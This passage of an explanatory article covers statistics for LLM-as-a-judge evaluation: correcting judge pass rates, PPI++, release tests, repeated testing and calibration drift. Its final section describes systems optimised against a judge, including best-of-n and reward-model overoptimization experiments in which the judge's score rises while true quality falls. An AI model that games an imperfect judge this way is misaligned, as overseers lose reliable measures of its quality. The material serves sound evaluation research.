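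Lee and colleagues recommend a slightly adjusted interval for small samples. It adds one success and one failure to each calibration count, so the judge's 25 out of 50 becomes 26 out of 52, and makes a similar change to the test count. The adjusted interval here is 78% to 93%, almost the same as the simple one. The adjustment matters more when a judge has made no errors. If a judge catches all ten bad responses in a small calibration set, the simple formula gives a specificity of exactly 100%, with no uncertainty.

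To test the adjusted interval, Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, using 1,000 test responses and 200 calibration responses. Over 10,000 repetitions, the interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time. An interval calculated without correcting for the judge's errors almost never did, except at a few true rates where those errors cancelled out. In the worked case, the uncorrected interval would be 89% to 93%, which excludes the best estimate of 85%.

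### Choosing which responses to label

Because the two kinds of label contribute unequally to the uncertainty, Lee and colleagues calculate how to divide a fixed number of labels between them. When both error rates are small, the shortest interval requires approximately

m₀ / m₁ = (1/y − 1) × √[ (1 − specificity) / (1 − sensitivity) ]

The team first labels a small pilot set, perhaps ten responses of each kind, to get rough error rates. It then uses the formula to allocate the remaining labels.

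For the worked case, the formula gives 67 unacceptable and 133 acceptable responses instead of 50 and 150. The formula is only approximate here because a specificity of 50% means a large error rate. Minimising the variance directly gives 77 and 123. Either split shrinks the margin by only about a quarter of a point.

The formula also shifts labels towards acceptable responses as the chatbot improves. When few responses are bad, the judge's leniency affects few verdicts and the uncertainty about its sensitivity matters more, so a team with a nearly perfect chatbot has less reason to spend all its effort on finding the rare bad responses.

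In practice, nobody knows whether a response is good or bad until an expert has read it. If a quarter of responses are bad, an expert has to read about 300 to find 77 bad ones. The team has then paid for 300 labels and might as well use them all. Allocation is more useful when the team already has labelled failures similar to the current chatbot's.

### Prediction-powered inference

Another method, prediction-powered inference (PPI), measures the average gap between the judge's and the experts' verdicts on some labelled responses, then subtracts that gap from the judge's pass rate. It does not use sensitivity or specificity.

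Suppose the experts label 200 more responses from the new version. They accept 168 (84%) and the judge passes 180 (90%), so the judge's pass rate is 6 points too high. PPI subtracts these 6 points from the judge's 90.8% pass rate on the test set, which gives an estimate of 84.8%.

PPI relies fully on the judge, which is a mistake if its verdicts are mostly noise. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) shows that PPI can then be less precise than the expert labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) solves this with a weight, λ:

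estimate = expert pass rate on the labelled responses + λ × (judge pass rate on the test set − judge pass rate on the labelled responses)

With λ = 1 this is ordinary PPI, and with λ = 0 it uses only the expert labels. PPI++ sets λ to minimise the variance, so with enough data the estimate is at least as precise as one from the expert labels alone. In the example, λ is about 0.6 and the estimate is 84% + 0.6 × 0.8%, or 84.5%.

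Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, for pass or fail verdicts, PPI++ is as precise as any method can be in large samples, PPI is less precise, and the Rogan–Gladen correction is the least precise of the three. For the worked case, their formulas give the following 95% margins if the true expert pass rate is 85% and experts label 200 randomly chosen responses from the new version.

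| Method | Margin in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen correction | ±7.7 |
| Expert labels alone, without the judge | ±4.9 |
| PPI | ±4.5 |
| PPI++ | ±4.2 |

With this judge, the Rogan–Gladen correction is considerably worse than ignoring the judge, and PPI++ is only slightly better than ignoring it.

The differences are larger for weaker judges. Chen and colleagues found in simulations that the Rogan–Gladen interval was about ten times as wide as the PPI++ interval when the judge's sensitivity and specificity were both 60%. They also used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 to predict which of two chatbots' answers people preferred on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models. The judges' J was between 0.14 and 0.46, and each calibration set had fewer than 50 labels. The 90% intervals averaged 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++, 35 to 44 with PPI and 76 to 96 with the Rogan–Gladen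 correction.

Chen and colleagues' comparison did not include an estimate from the human labels alone. The standard formula gives an interval about 25 points wide for that many labels, so these judges seem to have added little or nothing. Fiedler points out that the right response to a low J is often to treat every estimate more cautiously rather than switch methods.

The Rogan–Gladen correction has an important advantage over PPI, which Lee and colleagues show is biased when the share of acceptable responses differs between the calibration set and the test set. The worked case has this problem because the original 200 labels come from the previous version. Experts accepted 75% of those responses and the judge passed 86%, so PPI subtracts 11 points from the new version's 90.8% pass rate and gives 79.8%. That is too low, because the new version produces fewer bad responses for the judge to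 pass by mistake. The Rogan–Gladen correction allows for this and gives 85%, provided the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same for both versions.

The choice of method therefore depends on where the labels come from. If a team labels a random sample of responses from the version it wants to release, it should use PPI++. If it only has labels from earlier versions, it needs the Rogan–Gladen correction and a good reason to believe that the judge's error rates still apply to the new one.

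### How many expert labels a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that no unbiased method can do much better than PPI++. They assume that experts label a random sample of the chatbot's responses and that the team knows nothing about the judge's errors in advance. The judge's help then multiplies the value of each expert label by at most

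1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts'. In the worked case, ρ² is 0.35 for the new version, so the limit is 1.54. The 200 expert labels are worth about 283 when the judge grades 1,000 more responses, and at most 308 however many it grades.

Dorner and colleagues then considered a judge that is no more accurate than the chatbot it grades. They assumed that the judge agrees with the experts on at least half of the responses, but no more often than the experts accept the chatbot's responses. In that case, ρ² is at most one half, so the limit is two. A team that would need 400 labels without the judge still needs at least 200 with it.

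If experts pass 95% of a chatbot's responses, a judge that passed every response without reading it would agree with them 95% of the time. A real judge that agrees with them only 94% of the time makes more mistakes than that. Its verdicts may still carry some information, but not much. As the chatbot improves, a judge has to agree with experts more often to avoid the limit of two. The judge in the worked case agrees with experts more often than they accept the new version's responses, so the limit doesn't apply to it yet. If the expert pass rate rose to 98%, the limit would apply, and each label would be worth at most 1.19.

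High agreement with experts does not guarantee that a judge will reduce the number of expert labels needed, since the agreement can be due to chance. Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge's verdicts can be useless at any level of agreement from 50% to just below 100%.

The paper also calculates the possible savings on two benchmarks. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, the savings factor exceeded two only when leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, it stayed below two for every model. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts increased the savings somewhat, but the factor was still below two for models about as good as the judge.

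The limit is higher when judging is much easier than answering. If a judge makes half as many mistakes as the chatbot, the limit rises from two to four. A judge that can check answers against approved documents could plausibly be that accurate. The Mayo Clinic judge had such guidance, and given its correlation with the physicians' verdicts, each physician label would have been worth up to 3.4 labels used without the judge.

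If the team has to collect new labels for the Rogan–Gladen correction, it needs an even better judge for the correction to be worthwhile. Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction is more precise than using the same number of labels to grade the new version directly. With an expert pass rate of 90%, the judge needs a sensitivity and specificity of about 93% each. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met this condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, another benchmark.

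A judge can still save far more than half the labels if the same calibration is reused for many versions of the chatbot, but only if the judge's errors stay the same from version to version. The proof by Dorner and colleagues does not cover this case, because the team testing the chatbot then knows something about the judge's errors in advance.

### Testing whether a version meets the bar

To decide on a release, the team needs both an estimate of the pass rate and a rule that limits the risk of releasing a version that falls short. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test that uses the judge's verdicts and allows for the uncertainty in the judge's error rates.

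Their paper counts failures as positives, so its "true positive rate" is the specificity and its "false positive rate" is one minus the sensitivity. In terms of passes, the test assumes that the expert pass rate is at or below the release bar, b, and certifies the version only if the judge pass rate would be surprisingly high under that assumption. At the 5% level, a version exactly at the bar has about a 5% chance of being certified by mistake, and a worse version has a smaller chance.

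The first step is to find t, the judge pass rate that a version exactly at the bar would have on average. Replacing x with b in the equation for the judge pass rate gives t = (1 − specificity) + J × b, or 93.2% for a bar of 90%. The second step adds a margin for chance:

threshold = t + 1.645 × √[ t(1 − t)/n + b² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m₁ + (1 − b)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m₀ ]

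The square root is 1.48 percentage points and the margin is 2.4, so the threshold is about 95.6%. The team can certify an expert pass rate of 90% only if the judge passes at least 957 of the 1,000 responses. It passed 908, so the team should not release this version.

The test is strict because the calibration set is small. If the team knew the judge's error rates exactly, the threshold would be 94.5%. Feng and colleagues call the loss from having to estimate those rates the "oracle gap". Here, most of the gap comes from uncertainty in the sensitivity, even though the team measured it on three times as many responses as the specificity. For a chatbot exactly at the bar, 90% of responses are acceptable, so a small error in the sensitivity affects nearly all the verdicts.

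A test also has to certify good versions reasonably often. The following table compares this test with a direct one that doesn't use the judge. In the direct test, experts label 200 responses from the new version and must accept at least 187. The figures use the paper's approximations.

| True expert pass rate | Chance that the judge-based test certifies | Chance that the direct test certifies |
|---|---|---|
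| 90% | 5% | 5% |
| 93% | 24% | 39% |
| 95% | 49% | 84% |
| 98% | 85% | nearly 100% |
| 100% | 96% | 100% |

A version with a true pass rate of 95%, well above the bar, has only an even chance of passing the judge-based test. The team would do better to have its experts read 200 new responses.

Feng and colleagues derive a condition for choosing between the two tests. If both use the same number of expert labels and the judge grades a very large test set, the judge-based test is better when

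J² > [ (1 − b)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/(1 − x) + b² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/x ] / [ x(1 − x) ]

where x is the version's true expert pass rate. For a bar of 90% and a true rate of 95%, the right-hand side is 1.40 for this judge, while J² is only 0.23. A judge with equal sensitivity and specificity would need about 96% on both. Few of the judges in published comparisons with experts come near that.

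The paper's experiments used easier bars and less capable systems. In one set, small language models classified online comments as toxic or not, and Llama 3.1 8B judged their answers. In another, Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters judged the safety of responses from Alpaca-7B, an early chatbot. The tests kept mistaken certifications at about the intended 5%. The judge-based test certified more good systems than the direct test when the judge was reliable or the system was weak. Tests based on PPI usually did better than the judge-based test, but no practical method matched a test given the judge's exact error rates.

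The judge-based test does help more with diagnosis, because the team has to look at the two error rates separately. Feng and colleagues also found that adding known limits on the error rates can make the test more powerful. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds such limits into the estimate of the pass rate, and can allow the judge to be better on some kinds of response than on others. The gain depends on having good grounds for the limits. If a team merely assumes that its judge catches at least 80% of bad responses, its conclusion rests partly on that assumption rather than on evidence.

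The paper's theorem allows a 5% chance of a mistaken certification, plus a remainder that shrinks as the samples grow. It gives no figure for the remainder, although the paper describes the result as a guarantee for finite samples. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their approximation may be inaccurate for rare failures or very small calibration sets. They also warn against using the same labels to select a judge and to calibrate it. A team that can't avoid reusing labels should use a stricter significance level.

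### Testing until something passes

The 5% risk applies to a single test, but a development loop may contain many. Suppose a team tests 20 versions one after another, each with new data, and every version is exactly at the bar and so not good enough to certify. The chance that all 20 fail is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so the chance of at least one false release is 64%.

This is the worst case. A version with a true rate of 85% would pass the test in the worked example only about once in a thousand attempts, so the chance that at least one of 20 such versions passes is about 2%. Most versions released by mistake will be only slightly below the bar, which may do little harm if the team set the bar somewhat higher than it needed to.

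The risk of releasing a harmful upgrade grows quickly when a computer generates the candidates. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) simulated upgrades that were all slightly worse than the permitted limit. When 100 candidates were each tested at the 5% level and any that passed could be released, a harmful one got through in 97.5% of runs. Dividing the significance level by the number of candidates reduced this to 3.0%.

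Real tests in a development loop are not independent, because if a team uses one calibration set throughout, an error in it affects every version. In the worked case, the calibration set accounts for about 70% of the variance at the bar. A rough calculation puts the chance of at least one false release among 20 borderline versions at about a quarter, compared with 64% if the tests were independent. But false releases are then more likely to occur together. If the calibration set makes the judge look stricter than it is, the threshold is too low for every version, and grading more responses with the judge will not reveal the error.

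A low false-release rate also doesn't mean that most released versions are good. *The Price of Correlated Tests* (2026) considers a case with 1,000 flawed candidates for every 10 good ones. A test at the 5% level would clear about 50 flawed candidates and at most 10 good ones. For 99% of the cleared candidates to be good, the test could clear no more than about one flawed candidate in 10,000. The ratio is hypothetical, and a careful team's versions should be much better. But a team whose versions have failed many tests in a row has some reason to distrust the first pass.

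### Fresh test sets, stricter levels and sequential tests

One remedy is to keep a final test set that the developers never see. They can compare as many versions as they like on other data, choose one, and test only that version on the final set. The final test remains valid no matter how many versions they compared earlier. The simulation in *Certifying Model Upgrades* included this procedure.

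New data prevent developers from fitting the chatbot to particular questions, but if the team repeats the final test after each failure, every repeat is still another chance to pass by luck. The 64% figure is already based on new data for every test.

The team can allow for this by dividing the permitted risk equally among the tests, which is called the Bonferroni correction. With 20 planned tests, each gets 0.25%, and the total risk stays within 5% whether or not the tests are independent. In the worked case, this raises the threshold from 95.6% to 97.4%. Since this judge passes only 98% of good responses, a version would need an expert pass rate of almost 99% to have a 50% chance of passing. A team can instead divide the risk unequally, with 2.5% for the first test, 1.25% for the second and so on. The total never reaches 5%, and the early tests remain easier to pass.

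Reusing one final test set requires more care, because developers learn from each result. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) handles this by revealing only whether each version passed, and by dividing the permitted risk among all the possible sequences of decisions. If a release loop stops at the first pass, only one sequence leads to each new test, in which every earlier version failed, so dividing the risk by the number of planned tests is enough. The protection disappears if developers read the failed responses in the final set and fix them one by one. In practice, people who reuse benchmarks often overfit them less than the worst-case theory predicts, but a team can't assume that this will be true of its own test set.

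Experts label responses gradually, and the team would like to stop as soon as the evidence is clear. A sequential test lets the team check the result after every label without raising the risk of a false release. With an ordinary test, checking after every label and stopping at the first success raises that risk well above 5%.

*Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) explains these tests as a series of bets. The team starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against the assumption that the version is at or below the bar. For a bar of 90%, it could multiply its wealth by 0.97/0.90, or 1.078, each time an expert accepts a response, and by 0.03/0.10, or 0.3, each time an expert rejects one. If the true rate is exactly 90%, the bet is fair, because 0.9 × 1.078 + 0.1 × 0.3 equals 1, and if the rate is lower, the team loses on average.

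By Ville's inequality, wealth in a fair or losing game has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value. The team can therefore check its wealth after every label and release the version once that wealth reaches 20, at a risk of no more than 5%. *CELEUS* (2026), a method for evaluating language models with few labels, uses the same rule.

With these bets, the version passes after 40 acceptances if there are no rejections, and each rejection adds about 16 to the number of acceptances needed. If the true rate is 97%, the team needs around 80 labels on average. An ordinary test could certify a version after 29 straight acceptances, but only if the team had committed in advance to exactly 29 labels.

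A judge can still help the team choose which responses the experts should label. *Optimal Labelling Designs* bases that choice on the judge's verdicts on responses from both the old and the new version. The experts' labels then correct the judge's estimate of the change between versions, so the judge's errors affect how many labels the team needs but not the risk of a wrong decision.

Starting a new sequential test for each version brings back the problem of repeated testing, since every version has its own 5% chance of passing by luck. Dividing the risk among the versions works here too. For 20 versions, the required wealth rises from 20 to 400, but reaching it takes only twice as many acceptances in a row, 80 instead of 40.

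## Whether a calibration holds for the next version

The team in the worked case measured its judge's error rates on the previous version of the chatbot and used them to correct the new version's pass rate. This works only if the error rates are the same for both versions. Here, the judge would have to pass 98% of the new version's acceptable responses and 50% of its unacceptable ones, as it did with the previous version.

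### When only the mix of responses changes

The chatbot can improve even if the judge's error rates stay the same, as the calibration assumes. In the calibration set, 85% of the responses that the judge passed were good (147 of 172). If experts would pass 85% of the new version's responses, then 92% of the responses that the judge passes are good (833 of 908), because there are fewer bad responses for the judge to pass by mistake.

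Lee and colleagues simulated this situation to test the Rogan–Gladen correction, which uses only the judge's sensitivity and specificity. Half of the test responses were acceptable, while the share in the calibration set ranged from 25% to 75%. The correction was accurate on average across that range. The other three methods that used calibration data were accurate only when the two shares matched.

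The simulated judge had the same error rates on both sets, so the result doesn't show that real judges meet the assumption. Lee and colleagues find the assumption plausible because teams use the same judge and prompt on both sets, but they acknowledge that a response's length or style, or the type of question, could affect the verdict.

Fiedler worked out what happens when the assumption is false. The corrected pass rate is then wrong by

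error = [x × change in sensitivity − (1 − x) × change in specificity] / J

where x is the new version's expert pass rate and J comes from the old calibration. Suppose that x is 85% and the judge now catches 30% of bad responses instead of 50%. The error is 0.15 × 0.20 / 0.48, or about 6 percentage points, so the team would estimate 91% and think it had met its release bar of 90%. A fall of only 5 points in sensitivity would make the estimate 9 points too low, since it affects the 85% of responses that are good.

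### One judge, two chatbots

Fiedler first simulated a comparison between two chatbots whose true pass rates differed by 5 points. The judge's J was 0.3 for one chatbot and the same or higher for the other, and the correction used one set of error rates for both. When the two values of J differed by 0.3, the corrected difference in pass rates was further from the truth than the uncorrected one. PPI++, which used expert labels for each chatbot, remained fairly accurate.

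Fiedler then compared two small open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. The judge, Mistral Large, read each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. The benchmark's answer key replaced expert labels. Qwen represented the current version, which had a calibration set, and Gemma represented the proposed replacement, which did not. The results for biology were as follows.

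| | Gemma 3 | Qwen 2.5 | Gemma's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 76.6% | 71.8% | +4.8 |
| Judge's sensitivity | 0.75 | 0.99 | |
| Judge's specificity | 0.35 | 0.40 | |
| Judge's J | 0.09 | 0.38 | |
| Judge pass rate | 69.9% | 82.6% | −12.7 |
| Pass rate corrected with Qwen's calibration | 24.4% | 57.7% | −33.0 |

Gemma was the better model, but the corrected comparison put it 33 points behind Qwen, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points. Most of the difference in J comes from sensitivity, although Fiedler emphasises the judge's low specificity for Gemma. The judge wrongly failed a quarter of Gemma's correct responses and only about 1% of Qwen's. The correction assumed the 1% rate for both models, so it treated nearly all of Gemma's extra fails as real mistakes. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, also put Qwen ahead, by 22 points after correction.

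Calibrating the judge separately for each model removed the false lead but gave a uselessly wide interval, from −64 to +53 points. PPI++ with labels from both models got the direction right but overstated Gemma's lead, estimating it at about 15 points. Using PPI++ with the old labels doesn't remove the need for new ones. Fiedler proves that PPI++ gives unbiased results with another model's calibration only if it becomes the Rogan–Gladen correction.

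The mathematics questions show the risk of relying on significance tests. The judge's J was 0.40 for Gemma and 0.52 for Qwen, a difference that could have been due to chance, so a team might have decided that one calibration was enough. But the corrected comparison put Gemma 9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero, even though the two models were almost equally accurate.

Successive versions of one chatbot are usually more alike than models from two companies. The judge's task also probably lowered J, because the judge was marked wrong if it failed a model that chose the right answer after faulty reasoning. But developers swap the underlying model between versions, and how well judges perform on realistic conversations also varies by chatbot. In the suicide-risk study, for example, GPT-4o's agreement with clinicians was much higher for one chatbot than for another.

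### How repairs make a calibration obsolete

A team can break the assumption by fixing the failures the judge finds, even if the judge and the underlying model stay the same. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 responses, of which 300 are unacceptable. The judge always catches half of these, say those with a wrong phone number, and never catches the other half, based on an outdated policy. Its specificity is 50% and its sensitivity 98%, as in the worked case. The team then successfully repairs every failure the judge catches.

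| | Expert pass rate | Actual specificity | Judge pass rate | Estimate with the old calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repairs | 70% | 50% | 83.6% | 70% |
| After 100 repairs | 80% | 25% | 93.4% | 90.4% |
| After all 150 repairs | 85% | 0% | 98.3% | 100.6% |

The chatbot really has improved, from 70% to 85%. But the 150 bad responses that remain are all of a kind the judge never catches, so the judge's specificity has fallen to zero. It now fails 17 good responses and no bad ones, so developers who keep repairing what it fails will be changing only good responses.

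If the judge had missed a random half of the remaining bad responses, it would have passed 908 of the 1,000, as in the worked case. It passes 983 instead, well above the 957 the release test required, so the test would certify a chatbot that is 5 points below the bar. The team would get little warning, because a perfect chatbot would average 98% with this judge and could score 98.3% with slightly good luck.

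Real judges are somewhere between these two extremes, but good evidence suggests their errors are far from random. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, had judges grade the same items several times, at a setting that makes their output vary. On one benchmark, the correlation between a judge's errors from one run to the next was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. A correlation of 1 would mean the judge made the same mistakes every time.

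A judge can't detect some failures because it lacks the necessary information. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a chatbot that told a user it couldn't determine the cost of adding a second floor to a house, although one of its retrieved passages gave a price range. A judge given only the answer found nothing wrong in three attempts, but it caught the error when also given the passages. On a benchmark of factual claims, giving three judges the source text raised their J from 0.13–0.17 to 0.55–0.59. The cheapest judge with the source did much better than the most expensive one without it.

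*AutoRefine* (2026) found the same problem in a judge of computer code, which caught 5 of 13 failures. A second model classified 12 of the 13 as impossible to detect from the judge's material, because the code looked correct and failed only in hidden tests. This was too sweeping, since the judge flagged at least four of those 12, but it did miss most of the failures.

Missed failures can also share a topic that the rubric leaves out. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a chatbot that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. People who read 100 test conversations confirmed 23 distinct defects, but the automated release check had failed none of the conversations. The judge model often noticed problems with carts and order confirmations, but its rubric had no category for them, so the judge usually filed them under "brand voice". The release check didn't use the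 judge's scores, so the result reflects how the check was set up as much as how well the judge worked. Still, half of the 30 recurring problems the reviewers found were of kinds the rubric left out, and a team that fixed only what the rubric covered would have left them in place.

The example also optimistically assumes that every repair works. On a test of following instructions, Kumar and colleagues had a model revise its answers in response to a judge's complaints. When the judge couldn't see the instructions, the share of requirements that the answers met fell from 84% to 70%, and each further round made it worse. Telling the model to revise, without any complaints, raised the share to 87%. Withholding the whole task from a judge is unusual, but the results were nearly as bad when the judge saw the user's request without the detailed requirements.

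### When the judge model changes

Companies regularly replace the models that teams use as judges, and a newer model may be stricter, more lenient or worse at grading. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three open models score the same research proposals. The new Qwen was more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation. The new Gemma seemed slightly stricter overall, but it was stricter on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones. The new Mistral gave the same score to 93% of the proposals, although it wrote a specific explanation for each.

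Zhang and Yang suggest auditing about 200 judge calls before a team switches to a new judge. If more than half of the scores are identical, the team should not use the new judge. If the two judges' rankings differ by more than the rankings from repeated runs of one version, the team should regrade its responses or keep the old judge. If only the overall strictness has changed, the team can adjust the scores. In a test of this audit, GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.45 standard deviations, and the two put 12.5% of the audited proposals on different sides of the cut-off. The audit identified the kind of change but underestimated its size, since the two disagreed on 33% of a larger set, and adjusting the scores reduced this only to 19%.

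A judge that gives pass or fail verdicts is simpler to check. The team runs the new judge on the existing calibration set and recalculates sensitivity and specificity, which requires no new expert labels if the set still resembles the current chatbot's responses. Checking overall accuracy is not enough, because sensitivity and specificity can change even when accuracy doesn't. Yang and colleagues found no reliable change in accuracy in any of nine comparisons between neighbouring MiniMax releases, but sensitivity and specificity could still have changed.

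Providers can also change a model without telling its users. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes keeping a fixed set of human-labelled responses and having the judge regrade some of them continually. The responses and labels never change, so a lasting shift in the scores must come from the judge. In one test, Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, which raised most scores by 0.02 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 50 labelled responses and infrequent regrading, the method detected the change in 7% of runs. With 200 responses and more frequent regrading, it detected the change in all runs on chatbot answers and 83% of runs on summaries.

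Li's method uses a sequential test. An ordinary test repeated after every new score raised an alarm in 75% of runs in which nothing had changed. But a fixed set of old responses can't reveal changes in the chatbot. In the repair example, the judge would give those responses the same grades as before, and the monitor would raise no alarm while specificity fell to zero.

### New rubrics, users and topics

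A small edit to the judge's prompt can matter as much as a new model. When Li told the same judge to reserve the top score for flawless work and to choose the lower score when in doubt, its scores for summaries fell by 0.10 to 0.23. If the team changes only the wording of the prompt, it can have the judge regrade the old calibration set. If the team changes what counts as acceptable, the old expert labels are out of date too, and experts have to grade the affected criteria again.

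New topics can change a judge's error rates even when the chatbot and judge stay the same. In Fiedler's study, Mistral Large had a specificity of 0.80 when judging Qwen's engineering answers but only 0.34 for its law answers. If users began asking more legal questions, this judge would miss more of the chatbot's errors. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating error rates separately for groups such as short and long responses, correcting each group's pass rate and then combining the results. The same method could work for topics if the team knows which groupings matter and has enough labels in each.

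A judge tuned closely to recent cases can make larger errors after such a change than an untuned one. *PromptOps* tested this on conversations from online shops by abruptly changing the mix of human scores. Before the change, one automatically revised rubric had 58% less error than the original prompt, but just afterwards it had 12% more. Further revision restored part of the advantage. In seven of eight settings, revising the prompt whenever recent errors were high worked at least as well as revising it on a fixed schedule. However, the system received a correct human score immediately after every conversation, which no real team would have.

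### Relabelling a new version

The work required depends on what has changed.

| Change | What the team should do |
|---|---|
| Judge model or wording of its prompt | Regrade the old calibration set with the new judge |
| Standard for an acceptable response | Have experts relabel the affected criteria |
| Chatbot's underlying model, prompt or retrieval | Have experts label a sample from the new version |
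| Repairs based on the judge's fails | Have experts label a sample, especially of passes |
| Users or topics | Have experts label a sample from the new group |

Teams should also relabel when the corrected pass rate is close to 100%, or when users complain about a fault that the judge rarely flags. They should avoid changing the judge and the chatbot in the same round, because then they can't easily tell which change affected the score.

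Before relabelling for a release, the team stops changing the chatbot and the judge. It then draws a random sample of the new version's test responses. The sample should include passes and fails from every important topic. Experts grade the sampled responses without seeing the judge's verdicts.

Experts who check only the fails can't find bad responses that the judge passed, but developers may limit the check this way because they already read the fails. In the repair example, the experts would read 17 responses, find nothing wrong with any of them, and conclude that the judge was too strict. The team might then make it more lenient, even though all 150 bad responses were among the passes. A random sample of 20 passes would have contained at least one bad response 96% of the time.

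If fails are rare, the team can include more of them than a random sample would, as long as it weights the results:

expert pass rate = judge pass rate × share of sampled passes that experts accept + judge fail rate × share of sampled fails that experts accept

Suppose the experts read all 17 responses that the judge failed and 183 of the 983 it passed. They accept all 17 and reject 28 of the 183. The estimated share of all responses that the experts would accept is 98.3% × 155/183 + 1.7% × 100%, or 85%, with a margin of about 5 points either way. The judge caught none of the 28 bad responses the experts found.

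A much smaller sample can reveal a serious problem but can't establish that the old calibration still holds. After 100 repairs, the judge's specificity in the example is 25%. A random sample of 60 responses would contain about 12 bad ones, and the judge would catch about three of them. A judge whose specificity was still 50% would catch three or fewer about 7% of the time, so the team could easily dismiss the result as bad luck. The team would be safer estimating the new version's pass rate directly from a larger set of new labels than using a few labels to justify keeping the old correction.

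The bad responses that the judge passed also show how to improve it. It may need another criterion or access to the documents behind the answer. It may not need their full text, since Kumar and colleagues found that the most relevant 11% of the source text preserved 98% of a judge's ability to find errors. The improved judge then needs its own calibration.

### What relabelling costs

Experts who work at the speed of the human evaluators of clinical summaries need 33 hours to label 200 responses. Suppose a project has 20 rounds of development and two of its versions become candidates for release. Without a judge, experts who read 200 responses in each round would need 667 hours. With a judge, they might label 200 responses for the first calibration, 20 responses that the judge passed in each round, and 200 responses from each release candidate. Those 1,000 labels would take 167 hours, a quarter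 of the time.

Nearly all of this saving comes from the rounds between releases, when the judge is used to find regressions and nobody needs a precise pass rate. The judge saves little on the release decision. In the worked case, it narrows the margin from 200 fresh labels by less than one point, and after the repairs it could not narrow the margin at all. Fiedler likewise concludes that teams will often not get the full saving from a shared calibration, because they need labels from each model to check whether sharing is justified.

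A team that can't collect 200 labels for every candidate should at least keep the 20 passes per round, which take an expert a little over three hours.

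## Experiments in which a system is optimised against a judge

A team that repairs only the failures its judge finds is left with the ones the judge misses. If the team also picks the version with the highest score, that version is usually one that the judge overrates. Researchers have studied this by optimising a system against a judge and checking the results with a measure not used in the optimisation.

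### Why selection favours overrated responses

Suppose a judge's score for each version is its true quality plus an error. The top version may be good, or the error may have been in its favour, and usually both are partly true. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for how much of its lead is real. If quality and error are independent, both follow a normal distribution and the errors average zero, then

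expected quality = average quality + (score − average score) × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

Half of the winner's lead is real when the standard deviation of the errors equals that of quality, and a fifth is real when it is twice as large. The table applies the formula to versions whose expert pass rates have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and it gives leads over the average version in percentage points.

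| Versions tried | Standard deviation of the judge's error | Winner's lead in judge score | Winner's lead in expert pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 2 | 5.3 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 2 | 7.1 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 4 | 5.2 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 4 | 8.3 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 4 | 11.2 | 2.2 |

Trying 100 versions instead of 20 increases the overstatement by about a third, but doubling the judge's error multiplies it by 2.5.

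In this simple model, the winner still gets better as the team tries more versions. Quality falls only if the judge's largest errors favour bad responses. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives an example of a system with five possible responses, scored from 0 to 1. The judge gives its two highest scores to responses whose true quality is only 0.4 and 0.1, but the system rarely produces either. The system generates several responses and returns the one the judge scores highest, a method called best-of-n. Wahi's figures imply the following.

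| Responses generated | Average judge score | Average true quality | Share of returned responses that are overrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 4% |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 28% |
| 32 | 0.90 | 0.49 | 73% |
| 64 | 0.93 | 0.35 | 93% |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 100% |

Selection helps at first because most high-scoring responses are good. As selection continues, the two overrated responses displace the good ones. A calibration set of 200 ordinary responses would contain only about eight overrated ones, so the judge could look accurate before the optimisation began.

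Wahi also considers a judge that overrates the system's most common response. With this judge, choosing the higher-scoring of just two responses lowers the true quality from 0.31 to 0.18.

### The reward-model experiments of 2022

Gao and colleagues were the first to measure this rise and fall carefully. They used reward models, which are language models trained to predict which of two responses people will prefer. Developers use the scores from these models to train chatbots.

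The effects are small, so measuring them with people would have required a very large and expensive set of labels. The researchers instead used a fixed "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used most of these labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, using either best-of-n with up to 60,000 responses or reinforcement learning, which changes a model's weights to raise its score. The gold model then scored the results.

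The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-n, the gain in the gold score followed

gain = d × (α − β × d)

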